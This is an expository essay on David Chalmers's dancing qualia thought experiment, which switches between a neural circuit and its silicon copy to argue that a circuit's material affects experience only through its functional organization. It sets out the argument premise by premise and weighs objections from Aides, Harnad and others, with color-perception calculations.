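# The dancing qualia argument: switching between a neural circuit and its silicon copy

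## Experience, functional organization and the question of material

In the dancing qualia argument, a surgeon installs a silicon circuit in someone's head beside a neural circuit with the same function, and adds a switch that controls which one is active. Suppose the circuit's material affects experience, so that an apple looks red to this person when the neural circuit is active and blue when the silicon one is. Flipping the switch back and forth would then make the apple's color change for the person, but they would never remark on it, because their brain would keep working exactly as before.

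The philosopher David Chalmers devised the argument in the 1990s and gave its fullest early statement in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). If a neural circuit and its silicon copy produced different experiences, switching between them would change a person's experience without the person noticing. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that anyone could miss such a change while paying full attention, so he rejects the supposition that the experiences would differ. He concludes that a circuit's material affects experience only through what the circuit does.

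The dancing qualia argument concerns which physical properties of a brain give rise to experience. Some writers have proposed its biochemistry, others its quantum physics, and many say they do not know. Chalmers proposes the pattern of interaction among the brain's parts, which a system made of quite different material might share. He separates this question from the dispute between physicalists and dualists over whether experience is anything over and above physical processes. Physicalists and dualists can both ask what sort of physical system has experiences, and they can reach the same answer.

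### Functional organization

Qualia, or phenomenal properties, are what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. A "red experience" means the kind of color experience a person usually has when looking at red things.

Chalmers defines a functional organization by the number of components in a system, the number of states each component can be in, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. Similar rules determine the outputs. The definition leaves open what the components are. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the causal relations among the parts follow the rules.

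A system with two parts, A and B, can show how this works. Each part has the value 0 or 1. At every step, A takes the value of the input, and B takes the value A XOR B, computed from their values before the step, which is 1 if those values differed and 0 if they were the same. B's value is also the system's output. If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0.

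An engineer could replace B after the second step, when its value is 1, with a part of another material that follows the same rule, such as a relay instead of a transistor. If the engineer sets the new part to 1 before the system resumes, the sequence continues as it would have without the replacement. If the new part starts at 0, the sequence goes wrong immediately.

| Step | Input | A | B, original part throughout | B, replaced after step 2, state carried over | B, replaced after step 2, new part starts at 0 |
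|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, then reset to 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The error in the last column persists because B keeps track of whether A has so far passed it an odd or an even number of 1s. A replacement that starts with the wrong value will have the wrong value at every later step. This is why Chalmers's definition counts two systems as functional isomorphs only if they share their organization and are also in corresponding states at the time in question. His example is a sleeping twin, who has the same organization in a loose sense but plainly does not share the experiences of the twin who is awake.

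The rules also have to hold for inputs that never arrive. A tape that plays 0, 1, 1, 0 matches B on the run above, but it does not realize the organization, because if the first input had been 0, B would have shown 0 at the second step and the tape would still have shown 1. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper on what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation, Chalmers uses this requirement against the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam had argued that almost any physical system implements every finite-state machine, and Searle that the wall of a room could count as running a word processor.

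The requirement gets harder to meet as the number of parts grows. The two-part system has to meet eight conditions, one for each combination of A, B and the input. For a system of a billion parts with ten states each, Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), puts the number of conditions at about ten to the power of a billion. He is answering a suggestion that the Bolivian economy, or the contents of a pail, might happen to have the organization of a brain, which is extremely unlikely with so many conditions to meet.

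A system's functional organization can be described in more or less detail. Describing the two-part system by A alone, as a device that copies its input, is accurate but leaves the output entirely open. Describing a brain as two interacting hemispheres has the same defect, since a far simpler system could fit the description without behaving at all like a person. Chalmers therefore counts an organization as having a "fine enough grain" if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably the right one for brains, though a coarser level might do and a finer one might be necessary. If glial cells, which surround and support neurons, affect the processing, they count as components too.

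### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers's thesis, which he calls the principle of organizational invariance, is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. The principle is a conditional. Perhaps no silicon part could do everything a neuron does, in which case brains have no silicon isomorphs for the principle to apply to.

The name comes from a more general idea in the computation paper. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the system's pattern of causal interaction. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, and replacing its small parts with others that have the same local function. Few properties are invariant in this sense. Flying is not, because an airplane can keep its causal pattern while sitting on the ground. Digestion is not either, because metal parts that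 reproduced the causal pattern of a stomach would not break down food. In the two-part system, keeping track of odd and even survives the replacement of B, but the system's weight does not. Chalmers has to show that experience is more like keeping track of odd and even than like weight.

Chalmers follows David Armstrong and David Lewis in defining many mental states and processes, such as belief and learning, by their causal roles. Two systems with the same causal pattern will therefore share these automatically, apart from whatever the environment contributes. Armstrong and Lewis thought the same account applied to experience, but Chalmers disagrees. In his view, to be an experience of red is to have a particular feel, and it is an open question whether that feel always accompanies the causal role.

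Anyone who denies that a robot would have the same experiences as its human counterpart has two options, according to *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks 2018), a handout for a philosophy course. The first is to hold that the robot has no experience at all, although it is a functional isomorph of someone who does. Philosophers call this supposed case absent qualia, and it attracts those who think that consciousness requires a particular biochemistry. The second is to hold that the robot has experiences, but of a different kind from the human's. In a case of this kind, called inverted qualia, a system sorts colors exactly as other people do and calls the same things red, but red things give it the experience that others have when they see blue ones. Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan both discussed such cases in the 1980s.

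### Natural possibility

Whether absent and inverted qualia are possible depends on what "possible" means. Chalmers distinguishes logical possibility from natural possibility, which is possibility under the actual laws of nature. In his example, a plate released in a vacuum above a planet's surface could logically fly upward, but the laws of nature forbid it. His arguments about absent and inverted qualia concern only natural possibility.

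Chalmers makes this restriction because, earlier in the same book, he uses the logical possibility of absent and inverted qualia to argue against reductive functionalism, the view that having an experience is just being in a certain functional state. If that view were true, a functional isomorph without experience would be a contradiction, and Chalmers sees no contradiction. But conceiving of an exception to a law of nature is not evidence against the law, just as conceiving of a world without relativity is not evidence against Einstein's theory.

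This leaves room for the position Chalmers calls nonreductive functionalism, which holds that experience is distinct from organization but accompanies the right organization as a matter of natural law. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he accordingly describes absent and inverted qualia as logically possible but empirically impossible. In 2011 he added a note to the computation paper, asking readers to take its claims about mind and causal pattern as holding by natural law too.

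### The stand-off

Both sides had relied mostly on intuition about what happens in the actual world. In the best-known case for absent qualia, from 1978, Ned Block imagined every person in China doing the job of one neuron, with radio links in place of synapses. The population is too small by a factor of ten or a hundred, but this hardly affects the argument. If the people followed the right rules, the country would have the functional organization of a brain, and Block thought it bizarre to suppose that it would therefore have a mind of its own. Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a sequence of water pipes.

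The usual reply is that it is just as surprising that a brain has experiences. Nobody shown a hundred billion cells packed into a lump of gray matter would guess that it had them, yet it does. Chalmers also tries to weaken the intuition that the Chinese population would have no experiences by imagining it sped up a million times and shrunk to the size of a head. The result would look much like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons, and it is hard to say why neurons should be better at producing experience than the tiny people. Block answered that we know neurons can produce experience and do not know this of anything else. That is fair, but it supports only agnosticism about the Chinese population, and Block had set out to show something stronger.

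Observation is of little help, because an isomorph gives the same reports as the original, with the same conviction, whatever it experiences. Some philosophers have looked for a real case of absent qualia in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but, when pressed to guess, do far better than chance at telling what is there. Chalmers replies that these people are not functionally normal, because they cannot use the information in speech and action as freely as sighted people do. This difference is why anyone suspects that their visual experience is missing.

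Chalmers also appealed to simplicity. In each person's own case, experience goes together with information that is available for speech and action. The simplest law that fits this regularity does not mention material, and he suggests that adding a condition about material would be like adding an exception for gold objects to Newton's third law. He calls this argument somewhat tentative, understandably, since the regularity is based only on cases involving brains, and a law that mentions neurons fits those cases just as well.

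Chalmers uses thought experiments with silicon to take the question further. They assume that absent or inverted qualia are naturally possible and trace what would follow for a subject partway between neurons and silicon. The fading qualia argument replaces neurons step by step and applies only to absent qualia. The dancing qualia argument, which switches between a neural circuit and its silicon copy, applies to inverted qualia as well. Chalmers presents neither as a proof, and compares them to Schrödinger's cat, which did not refute any interpretation of quantum mechanics but was awkward for all of them to account for. He writes that an opponent can still hold out, but would have to accept more than she might have expected.

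### Publication, and an earlier switch

Chalmers summarizes the argument in a few paragraphs of the computation paper, which he wrote in 1993. The paper went unpublished until 2011, when, according to the Australian National University's record, the *Journal of Cognitive Science* printed it. In it, Chalmers refers readers to his detailed version of the argument, which came out in 1995 as a chapter of *Conscious Experience*, a collection edited by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

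In December of that year, *Scientific American* published a popular version of the argument in a box attached to Chalmers's article *The Puzzle of Conscious Experience* (1995). In this version, the switch swaps a whole visual cortex, and the color changes from red to purple. Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who were looking for the brain processes that accompany consciousness, also contributed a box to the article. They praised Chalmers for facing the problem directly but said they were less enthusiastic about some of his thought experiments. The argument then became part of the seventh chapter of *The Conscious Mind*, which, according to Chalmers's page on the book, grew out of his 1993 doctoral dissertation and appeared in April 1996.

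Philosophers already knew a switch of this general kind from a piece of comic fiction, Dennett (1978), *Where Am I?*. Daniel Dennett made up the first version in 1976. The narrator, also called Dennett, has had his brain moved to a vat in Houston, from which it controls his body by radio. The technicians have secretly built a computer duplicate of the brain. They feed it the same signals from the body, and for weeks its outputs match the brain's exactly. Then they show him a master switch with one position for the brain and one for the computer. When he flips it, he notices nothing but the click. He can even flip it in the middle of a sentence and continue speaking without interruption.

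Dennett uses this case to raise puzzles about persons. His narrator wonders where he is, and which of the two would be him if someone connected the spare to another body. He isn't troubled that the switch makes no detectable difference, which he takes as good news about the spare. Chalmers's switch exchanges only a small part of the brain, a tenth or less, so there is little temptation to think that one person has replaced another. Chalmers also supposes, for the sake of argument, that the two materials give rise to different experiences. The subject's experience would then change greatly without the subject noticing, so the lack of a detectable difference is no longer reassuring.

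Dennett's story ends with a flip of the switch that everybody notices. The brain and the computer have drifted slightly out of step, and the difference has grown. When the narrator next throws the switch, in front of an audience, a second voice bursts out that it has spent two weeks trapped in a body it could not control. As in the last column of the table, the spare is in the wrong state, so it is not a functional isomorph of the part it replaces, and the difference shows in behavior. Chalmers stipulates that his backup circuit is in the corresponding state, so switching to it cannot cause such an outburst.

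## The switch and the argument, premise by premise

Inverted qualia, such as one person seeing blue where another sees red, cause no obvious trouble as long as the two experiences belong to different beings. *Let's Dance!* (Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998), a critique of the dancing qualia argument, explains that this is because quite different experiences can fit the same thoughts and behavior equally well. A person may be unable to say what a single color experience is like by itself, but can say how it compares with another. Chalmers therefore needs one being to have both experiences, one right after the other, and he uses the switch to arrange this.

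### From neurons to silicon

Chalmers begins with a series of brains that leads from neurons to silicon. At the first step, a chip replaces a single neuron. Transducers turn the electrical signals and chemical ions that reach the chip into digital signals, the chip computes a response, and effectors turn it into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neighboring neurons need. At the next step, chips replace two adjacent neurons. These chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need no transducers or effectors between them. The silicon region grows from brain to brain, with transducers and effectors only along its edge, until no neurons remain. Every brain in the series is a functional isomorph of every other, so they all produce the same behavior.

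Such a series might be impossible. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, cautions that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human is not obviously possible, because in oxygen-rich air it would exhale silicon dioxide, the main component of sand. The series requires much less, since a chip has to match a neuron's inputs and outputs but not its chemistry. Chalmers allows that even this may be impossible if neurons do something that no chip can compute, but his principle is a conditional, so this would not refute it.

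Gradual replacement might be impossible for purely practical reasons, such as too little room in the skull for the chips. Chalmers replies that it will surely be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. This is reasonable, but it means that the argument applies directly only to isomorphs connected by a chain of small replacements, and covers other isomorphs only by extrapolation.

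Chalmers now supposes, in order to refute the supposition, that the all-neuron brain has a red experience of an apple and the all-silicon brain has a blue one. His argument allows the experience to shift gradually through purple or to stay red until a single chip turns it blue. He compares brains in which chips have replaced the neurons in 10 percent steps, from all neurons to all silicon. He argues that red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. At least one pair of neighboring brains must therefore have experiences different enough that a person who had both would notice the difference.

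Chalmers takes himself as the first member of this pair and calls the second Bill. They differ physically in one small region, at most a tenth of the brain, where Chalmers has neurons and Bill has chips. Chalmers supposes that Bill sees blue, but admits that Bill's experience may be closer to red than blue is.

The pair may lie far from the neural end of the series. If the noticeable jump falls between 60 and 70 percent, the subject's brain is already 60 percent silicon, though the subject still thinks and acts normally, as every subject in the series does. But the evidence that attentive people notice large changes in their experience comes from people with ordinary brains, and an opponent might say that it is weak evidence about a brain that is mostly chips. Chalmers answers a similar worry about part-silicon subjects by saying that their reasoning is unimpaired, so no malfunction would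 explain such a mistake about their own experience.

### Installing the backup circuit

The surgeon installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the subject's head as a backup, with its own transducers and effectors. Flipping the switch moves the neural circuit's outgoing connections aside and attaches the silicon circuit's effectors in their place.

Chalmers describes two ways to wire the switch. In one, both circuits receive the same inputs all the time, but only one has working outputs. If the two start in the same state and follow the same rules, their states continue to match, and the backup can take over whenever the switch flips.

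In the other, the backup is isolated, with no inputs or outputs until the switch flips. Chalmers says only that this would change a few details, but one of them matters a good deal. An isolated circuit doesn't keep up with events, and a circuit in the wrong state is not an isomorph of the one it replaces. The surgeon therefore has to put it into the right state at the moment of the flip, as van Heuveln and colleagues point out for their version of the experiment, which exchanges a whole visual cortex. Isolation also has an advantage, since the backup does nothing before the flip. With shared inputs, it is already processing information about the apple, and someone might suggest that it is already adding something to the subject's experience.

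The table shows what happens at each stage if material does affect experience and Bill sees blue.

| Stage | Circuit acting on the rest of the brain | Idle circuit | Experience of the apple | What the subject calls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Neural | None | Red | Red |
| Backup installed, switch not yet flipped | Neural | Silicon | Red | Red |
| After the flip | Silicon | Neural | Blue | Red |
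| After flipping back | Neural | Silicon | Red | Red |

According to Chalmers, installing the backup leaves the experience red because the new circuit plays no part in the subject's processing. After the switch is flipped, the subject is physically just like Bill, except for a neural circuit that no longer affects anything and that the surgeon could even destroy. Since Bill has a blue experience, the subject now has one too. Flipping the switch repeatedly makes the experience alternate between red and blue, so that the colors "dance" before the subject's eyes.

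### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A person and their silicon isomorph have noticeably different experiences, such as red and blue. (This is the supposition that Chalmers wants to refute.)
2. Somewhere in the series between them, two neighbors that differ in at most a tenth of their makeup have noticeably different experiences.
3. If the surgeon gives one neighbor the other's circuit as a backup, flipping the switch gives that neighbor the other's experience.
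4. The flip leaves the subject's functional organization just as it would have been without the flip, so the subject does not notice the change.
5. It is very implausible that a rational subject who is paying full attention could undergo such a change without being able to notice it.
6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore very implausible.

Chalmers intends steps 2 to 4 to follow deductively from step 1 and the design of the experiment. Step 5 is a judgment of plausibility. Van Heuveln and colleagues divide the argument the same way. They accept step 5 but object to the deduction, because in their view a difference between two systems need not be a change that either of them experiences.

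The deductive part also rests on assumptions. Step 2 requires the series of brains to be possible. Step 3 assumes that two systems with the same present physical makeup have the same experiences, and that an idle circuit makes no difference. Step 4 assumes that noticing is a matter of functional organization, or at least that replacing a circuit with an isomorph could not produce a new judgment.

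Doubts about these assumptions limit how far the argument can lower the probability of step 1. Step 1 leads to dancing qualia unless one of the assumptions is false, so its probability is at most the probability of dancing qualia plus the probability that some assumption is false. Someone who gives dancing qualia a 2 percent chance, and thinks there is a 15 percent chance that some assumption is false, can still give step 1 a probability of up to 17 percent. Making dancing qualia seem even less likely to this person would lower that limit by at most 2 percentage points, because the other 15 come from doubt about the assumptions.

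In support of step 5, Chalmers points out that the molecules in our neurons move and change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same job. Evolution would have kept the job stable, but there was no selection pressure to keep the other physical details stable. If changes in those details could alter experience without anyone noticing, everyone's qualia might be dancing right now. Chalmers thinks we dismiss this possibility because we assume that people can notice significant changes in their experience, and someone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption. He considers dancing qualia, like the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago, coherent but not a serious empirical hypothesis.

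Step 5 rests on the general assumption that experience and cognition fit together in the actual world, which van Heuveln and colleagues call the Coherence Principle. They note that it has rare exceptions, such as blindsight, so Chalmers can offer at most strong evidence. An attentive, healthy subject who missed a change from red to blue would be a much stranger exception than blindsight, where the patient's abilities are visibly impaired.

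### How big the jump has to be

Step 2 depends on a pigeonhole argument. Suppose the experiences at the two ends of the series are D just-noticeable differences apart. If each of the ten steps covered less than D/10, all ten together would cover less than D, and the series would never reach the other end. At least one step must therefore cover D/10 or more. Any unevenness makes the largest step bigger than it would be if all ten were equal.

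Red and blue on a standard computer screen give an idea of the size of D. CIELAB, a color space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976, gives each color three coordinates. One is for lightness, one runs roughly from green to red, and one from blue to yellow. A chart from TU Berlin lists screen red at (53.23, 80.07, 67.19) and screen blue at (32.30, 79.19, −107.86). The 1976 formula treats the difference between two colors as the ordinary straight-line distance between their coordinates:

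√((53.23 − 32.30)² + (80.07 − 79.19)² + (67.19 + 107.86)²) ≈ 176

By a common estimate, a just-noticeable difference is about 2.3 of these units. Red and blue are then about 77 just-noticeable differences apart, so at least one of the ten steps covers 7.7 or more.

The calculation assumes that a whole difference is never larger than the sum of its parts. The known departure from exact addition in color perception helps Chalmers. When people compare two colors with the color midway between them, they usually judge the two halves to add up to more than the whole, an effect that *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) calls "diminishing returns". If the ten steps behave the same way, they add up to more than D, and the largest must be bigger than D/10.

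The figure of 77 is only an illustration, and probably too high. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) showed eight people sets of three objects, two of the same color and one slightly different, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Each person did about 12,000 trials. The measured thresholds differed greatly from those implied by the 1976 formula and were much closer to those implied by two later formulas, from 1994 and 2000. The 2000 formula puts screen red and blue only about 53 units apart. Hong and colleagues drew their comparison contours at 2.5 units to match the general size of the thresholds they had measured. If one threshold is 2.5 units, red and blue are about 21 thresholds apart, and the largest of ten steps between them covers at least 2.1 thresholds.

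Dividing a large difference by ten gives only a rough figure and is not strictly valid, because the 2000 formula does not always behave like a true distance, as *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* illustrates.

A different method gives a higher number. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) asked eight observers to adjust the color of a disk until it looked qualitatively different from the ring around it, which takes a much larger change than a barely detectable one. They estimate that the cube of all screen colors holds on the order of a thousand qualitatively distinct regions, each about ten threshold steps across. Each edge of the cube therefore spans about ten regions. Red and blue sit at opposite corners of one face, so the straight line between them passes through about fourteen regions, and a tenth of that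 line covers about fourteen threshold steps. The estimate of a thousand regions is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and it uses the strictest observer's standard.

All these estimates put the guaranteed jump above one threshold, so step 2 holds for red and blue. But Chalmers simplifies when he lets Bill see blue. The reasoning guarantees only a jump of two to fourteen threshold steps, which might take the apple from one red to a visibly different red. The thresholds also come from colors that people saw side by side. The switch would present one color after the other in the same place, and people might need a larger difference to notice the change.

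### Very mild inversions

If the experiences of a person and their silicon isomorph are similar enough, no step between them has to be noticeable. Chalmers gives the example of a dark red and a slightly darker red, with nine shades between them such that nobody can tell any shade from the next. If the person sees the dark red and the isomorph sees the darker one, each of the ten steps can be too small to notice, and we would then expect the subject to notice nothing when the switch flips.

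Switching more of the brain at once would narrow this gap. Chalmers thinks the share might go up to 20 or 25 percent. At half the brain, someone could reasonably say that the switch creates a new person, who has no earlier experience to compare with. The table shows the guaranteed jump for each share and the largest difference still compatible with the argument.

| Share of the brain exchanged | Steps from end to end | Guaranteed jump from red to blue, 1976 formula | Guaranteed jump, 2000 formula | Largest difference that could escape |
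|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7.7 | 2.1 | About 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 15 | 4.2 | About 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 | 5.3 | About 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 38 | 11 | About 2 |

*All differences are in just-noticeable steps, taken as 2.3 units in the 1976 formula and 2.5 units in the 2000 formula.*

Chalmers has a better way to narrow the gap. Experience probably does not depend equally on every part of the brain. If color experience depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, the surgeon can replace that whole area at once and leave nearly all of the brain unchanged. A single flip of the switch then takes the subject's experience from one end of the range to the other, so the argument works against even the mildest inversion that a person could notice.

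*What Panpsychists Should Reject*, a paper on whether Chalmers's principle is compatible with the view that mind is a fundamental feature of matter, sets up the experiment this way from the start. It distinguishes the total neural correlate of an experience, the smallest set of neural activity sufficient for having it, from the core neural correlate, the part that makes it this experience and not another. The switch exchanges only the core neural correlate of a red experience, so there is no longer any need for a series of brains or for dividing D by ten.

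This version assumes that material matters in the core, but an opponent could say that it matters elsewhere too. Perhaps a silicon core surrounded by neurons still gives a red experience, which turns blue only when the surroundings are silicon as well. The surgeon would then have to replace more of the brain, and might have to do it in steps again. The small-area version is more convincing if whatever makes an experience red, including any contribution from the material, is in one place.

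Chalmers also argues that a gap this small does not matter. He sees no reason why the world should allow slight inversions but no larger ones, and he adds that if it did, the differences between isomorphs would be too slight to be interesting. The first point seems right about inversions. A law that let colors trade places only when they were within ten just-noticeable differences of each other would have to depend on how finely humans happen to see color. But a material could have a slight effect without inverting anything. Silicon might make every red a shade darker, just as two violins built to the same plan can sound a little different. Such an effect would not be arbitrary, and the dancing qualia argument in its one-tenth form cannot rule it out. Even an effect this slight would make the principle of organizational invariance strictly false.

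Chalmers mentions a further gap, for experiences at the edge of the visual field that the subject is not attending to.

### Speed and history

Chalmers defines functional organization without specifying how long each step takes, so a silicon brain that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain can still be its functional isomorph. However, a surgeon could not expect a circuit from the fast brain to work in the human one, so Chalmers proposes running the experiment with a slowed-down version of the fast brain. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the slowed-down brain has the same experiences as the human one. The fast brain's experiences could then differ only if speeding it back up changed them, and Chalmers thinks it would be quite arbitrary for speed to turn an experience of red into one of blue if nothing else could.

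The switch can connect a person's brain only to a system that works at the speed of neurons. This restriction matters little for a silicon chip, but it matters more for Block's population of China, whose members would pass messages by radio and work far more slowly than neurons. To extend his conclusion to that population, Chalmers has to add that speed makes no difference to experience, which the dancing qualia argument does not itself support.

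History raises a similar problem for step 3. Bill may have had his silicon circuit all his life, while the subject began using one a moment ago. Chalmers imagines someone who thinks birthplace affects color experience, so that if two physically identical twins were born in different hemispheres, the northern twin would see red and the southern twin green. Flipping the switch doesn't change the subject's past, so it can't test this idea. If experience depended on the past in this way, the subject might become physically just like Bill and still see red.

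Chalmers agrees that a person's history affects their experience by shaping their brain. The argument has a gap only if history also affects experience without leaving a trace in the brain or anywhere near it. He describes this as a kind of action at a distance, from past events to present experience, and sees little reason to believe in it.

### Noisy neurons

Step 4 compares what happens after the flip with what would have happened without it. The subject's brain keeps changing after the flip, as when the subject looks out of the window or remembers an appointment. Chalmers claims that these changes are the same as they would have been if nobody had touched the switch. In a deterministic brain, this follows from the setup, because the two circuits are in corresponding states and follow the same rules, so they send the same outputs to the rest of the brain. The subject therefore does not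 cry out in surprise, since that would not have happened without the flip. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers adds that any unusual reaction would mean that the two circuits differed functionally, contrary to what he has stipulated.

Nir Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, supposes that the brain is indeterministic, and that its random changes happen on the same timescale as things people perceive, such as the ringing of tinnitus. A neural circuit A and its isomorph B could then start in the same state, receive the same inputs and still diverge. As the switch flipped back and forth, the rest of the brain would receive output from A, then B, then A again. This combined output might include sequences that A could never have produced alone, so the subject might notice that something was wrong.

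Aides compares this to a program that generates abstract videos with some randomness. Two runs from the same starting point give slightly different videos, and a viewer might be unable to tell which is which. But if someone makes a third video by alternating frames from the two, the viewer may easily see that something is off. Aides grants that the switching might still go unnoticed, because tinnitus and the visual noise people see with their eyes closed already seem rather like spliced output. But he objects that Chalmers is not entitled to rule out that the subject would notice.

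Aides is right about one of the two wirings, and the two-part system from the first section shows why. In that system, a fixed rule sets part B's next value. Suppose B is noisy and takes the wrong value one time in ten. Two copies of B that start with the same value and receive the same inputs will disagree 18 percent of the time after one step and 45 percent of the time after five. If an engineer switches between the copies after the fifth step, the next output will break the rule about 46 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent without the switch. Someone who watched many such switches could easily see that something happened at the flip.

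The trouble arises because the two copies run separately. If the engineer copies the active part's current value into the spare at each flip, the next output breaks the rule the usual 10 percent of the time. An isolated backup circuit needs this kind of updating anyway. In the video case, the second computer would draw each new frame from the last frame on the screen, whichever computer made it, so either computer could have produced the resulting video alone.

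Chalmers's definition of a functional isomorph uses rules that fix a single next state. For a noisy brain, the definition needs a small change so that the rules give the probability of each next state. If two circuits have the same probabilities and the surgeon copies the state across at every flip, every possible course of events is exactly as likely with the flips as without them.

Even with the wiring that lets the circuits drift apart, the objection would not help someone who thinks that silicon changes experience, because two neural circuits would drift apart too. A surgeon who switched between them would cause the same glitches, although both circuits were made of neurons and neither gave a blue experience. A subject who noticed a glitch would be noticing the drift, and could still miss a change from red to blue.

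With noise, there is no single thing the subject would have done without the flip, so we can't say the flip leaves their behavior unchanged. Just after a flip, the subject might even say, by chance, that the apple has changed color. But if the state is copied across, they would have been just as likely to say so without the flip.

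## Whether a change of experience could go unnoticed

According to step 5, a rational person who is paying full attention would be able to notice such a change of experience. Unless this is true, the subject's failure to report a change is not a problem for someone who thinks material matters. Chalmers allows that an unnoticed change may be logically possible, though he thinks the case is so extreme that it is only barely possible.

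Someone might go further and claim that qualia, by nature, differ only in ways their owner can notice. Dancing qualia would then be a contradiction, and step 5 would need no evidence. Chalmers considers this claim controversial and does not rely on it.

The wording of the premise excludes several kinds of ordinary counterexample. The change must be significant, which rules out differences too slight for anyone to detect. The subject must be paying attention, which rules out changes at the edge of vision, and must be rational, which rules out people who deny being blind after brain damage, because their reasoning is impaired. The subject only has to be able to notice the change, so it doesn't matter if they don't remark on it. With these exclusions, the premise fits everyday life well. Its critics mostly doubt that evidence from everyday life extends to a person whose brain can be switched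 between a neural circuit and a silicon copy.

### Noticing as a judgment and noticing as a feeling

Noticing a change in one's experience means judging that it has changed, but philosophers disagree about what a judgment is. On a functional account, a judgment is a state defined by its causes and effects. Judging that an apple has changed color normally results from seeing it change, and it inclines a person to look again and mention it later. Others hold that noticing is at least partly a feeling, such as the jolt people get when the lights go out.

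On the functional account, the subject does not notice, because the flip changes no state that is defined by its causes and effects.

Chalmers thinks that even people who reject the functional account should accept that the subject would not notice the switch. A new judgment such as "my qualia just flipped" would need some basis in the subject's brain. The neurons outside the switched circuit cannot provide it, since they do exactly what they would have done without the switch. The chips are unlikely to provide it either, since they only do the job of the neurons they replaced. Chalmers says there is "no room" for the new judgment, unless it occurs in a mind separate from the body.

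Chalmers uses the same reasoning against Searle's case of a patient whose brain is gradually turning to silicon. The patient wants to cry out about going blind, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. They have acquired new beliefs, a new desire and a sense of amazement, none of which changes how the brain works. If beliefs depended on the brain in this way, the same organization would produce pleasure at the pretty colors when it was built from neurons and despair when it was built from silicon. Chalmers grants that it might just seem plausible for a change of material to turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he finds it much harder to believe that it could produce a whole new train of thought.

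Chalmers's reasoning is convincing about Searle's patient, but less so about a bare feeling that something has changed. If noticing is just a feeling, perhaps the subject does notice. Chalmers considers this in a passage of his computation paper that Harnad (2012) quotes in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*. Chalmers writes that this kind of noticing would be a "thin event" and "utterly impotent," because it could not change the system's processing, and the system could not even mention it. The subject would feel a jolt and then go on thinking, planning and talking as though the apple had stayed red.

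The objection that the jolt would have no effect on behavior is weaker than it first appears. If the physical workings of the brain account for everything people do, then no feeling adds anything to the explanation, including the ordinary look of red. Harnad says as much about feeling in general. The jolt is peculiar because it would conflict with everything else in the subject's mind. The subject would feel it while judging that nothing had happened, whereas an ordinary experience of red comes with the judgment that something looks red. Someone who believes in felt noticing therefore still has to accept that a rational, attentive person could be unable to judge that their experience has changed, which is nearly as strange as the person not noticing at all.

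### Harnad's furnace

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects that the subject reports no change only because Chalmers has stipulated it. Harnad is arguing against the broader thesis that the right computation is enough for a mind. A computer simulation of a furnace does not heat a house, and a simulation of the solar system contains nothing that moves in orbit. Nobody mistakes these simulations for the real thing, because anyone can observe heat and motion. Only the one who has a feeling can observe it, so a simulation without feelings could look from outside just like something that has them.

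If feeling, like heat, depends on physical properties that a computation can describe but does not have, then switching between a brain and its computational copy might turn feeling on and off. Harnad thinks that only the subject could know this, and that the subject could do nothing to reveal it, because Chalmers requires both versions to behave alike. Both would say "I am feeling", but only the one that feels would be right. Harnad concludes that Chalmers's argument yields only what its premise already assumed.

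As an analogy, suppose a house has a gas furnace and an electric heater that supply exactly the same heat, and the owner can switch between them. There is a flame only when the furnace is on, but the thermostat shows the same temperature either way, so the steady reading is no evidence that the electric heater has a flame.

In his main argument, Chalmers derives the subject's judgment that nothing has changed from the stipulation, supposes with his opponent that the experience has changed, and finds the combination incredible. The objection would be a good one if he instead used the subject's silence as evidence that the experience stays the same, as he comes close to doing when he imagines actually running the experiment. Step 5 contributes the expectation that people know about their own experiences, whereas nobody expects a thermostat to know about flames.

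Harnad also objects that Chalmers gives no reason why the difference between the two states should be "thin," and says it could be as great as the difference between "mental day and nonmental night." But Chalmers used "thin" to describe the noticing of the difference, and his argument needs the difference in experience to be large.

Day and night are also a poor example. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, mentions a serious scientific hypothesis that ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If such gaps exist, we should expect nobody to notice them, because the subject isn't conscious during a gap. In the dancing qualia case the subject is conscious the whole time, so a switch between red and blue would be much harder to miss than a switch between feeling and its complete absence.

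Chalmers replied to Harnad in 2012 that the point concerns the subject's own view. This answers the part of the objection that depends on feelings being invisible to other people. Harnad says that only the subject could detect the change, so he needs to explain how the subject detects it. The subject cannot do so by forming a new judgment, because the thought experiment rules that out by stipulation. If the subject detects it by feeling alone, they feel that something has changed while sincerely believing that nothing has. Harnad insists that noticing feels like something, but he does not explain how a person could be in this state.

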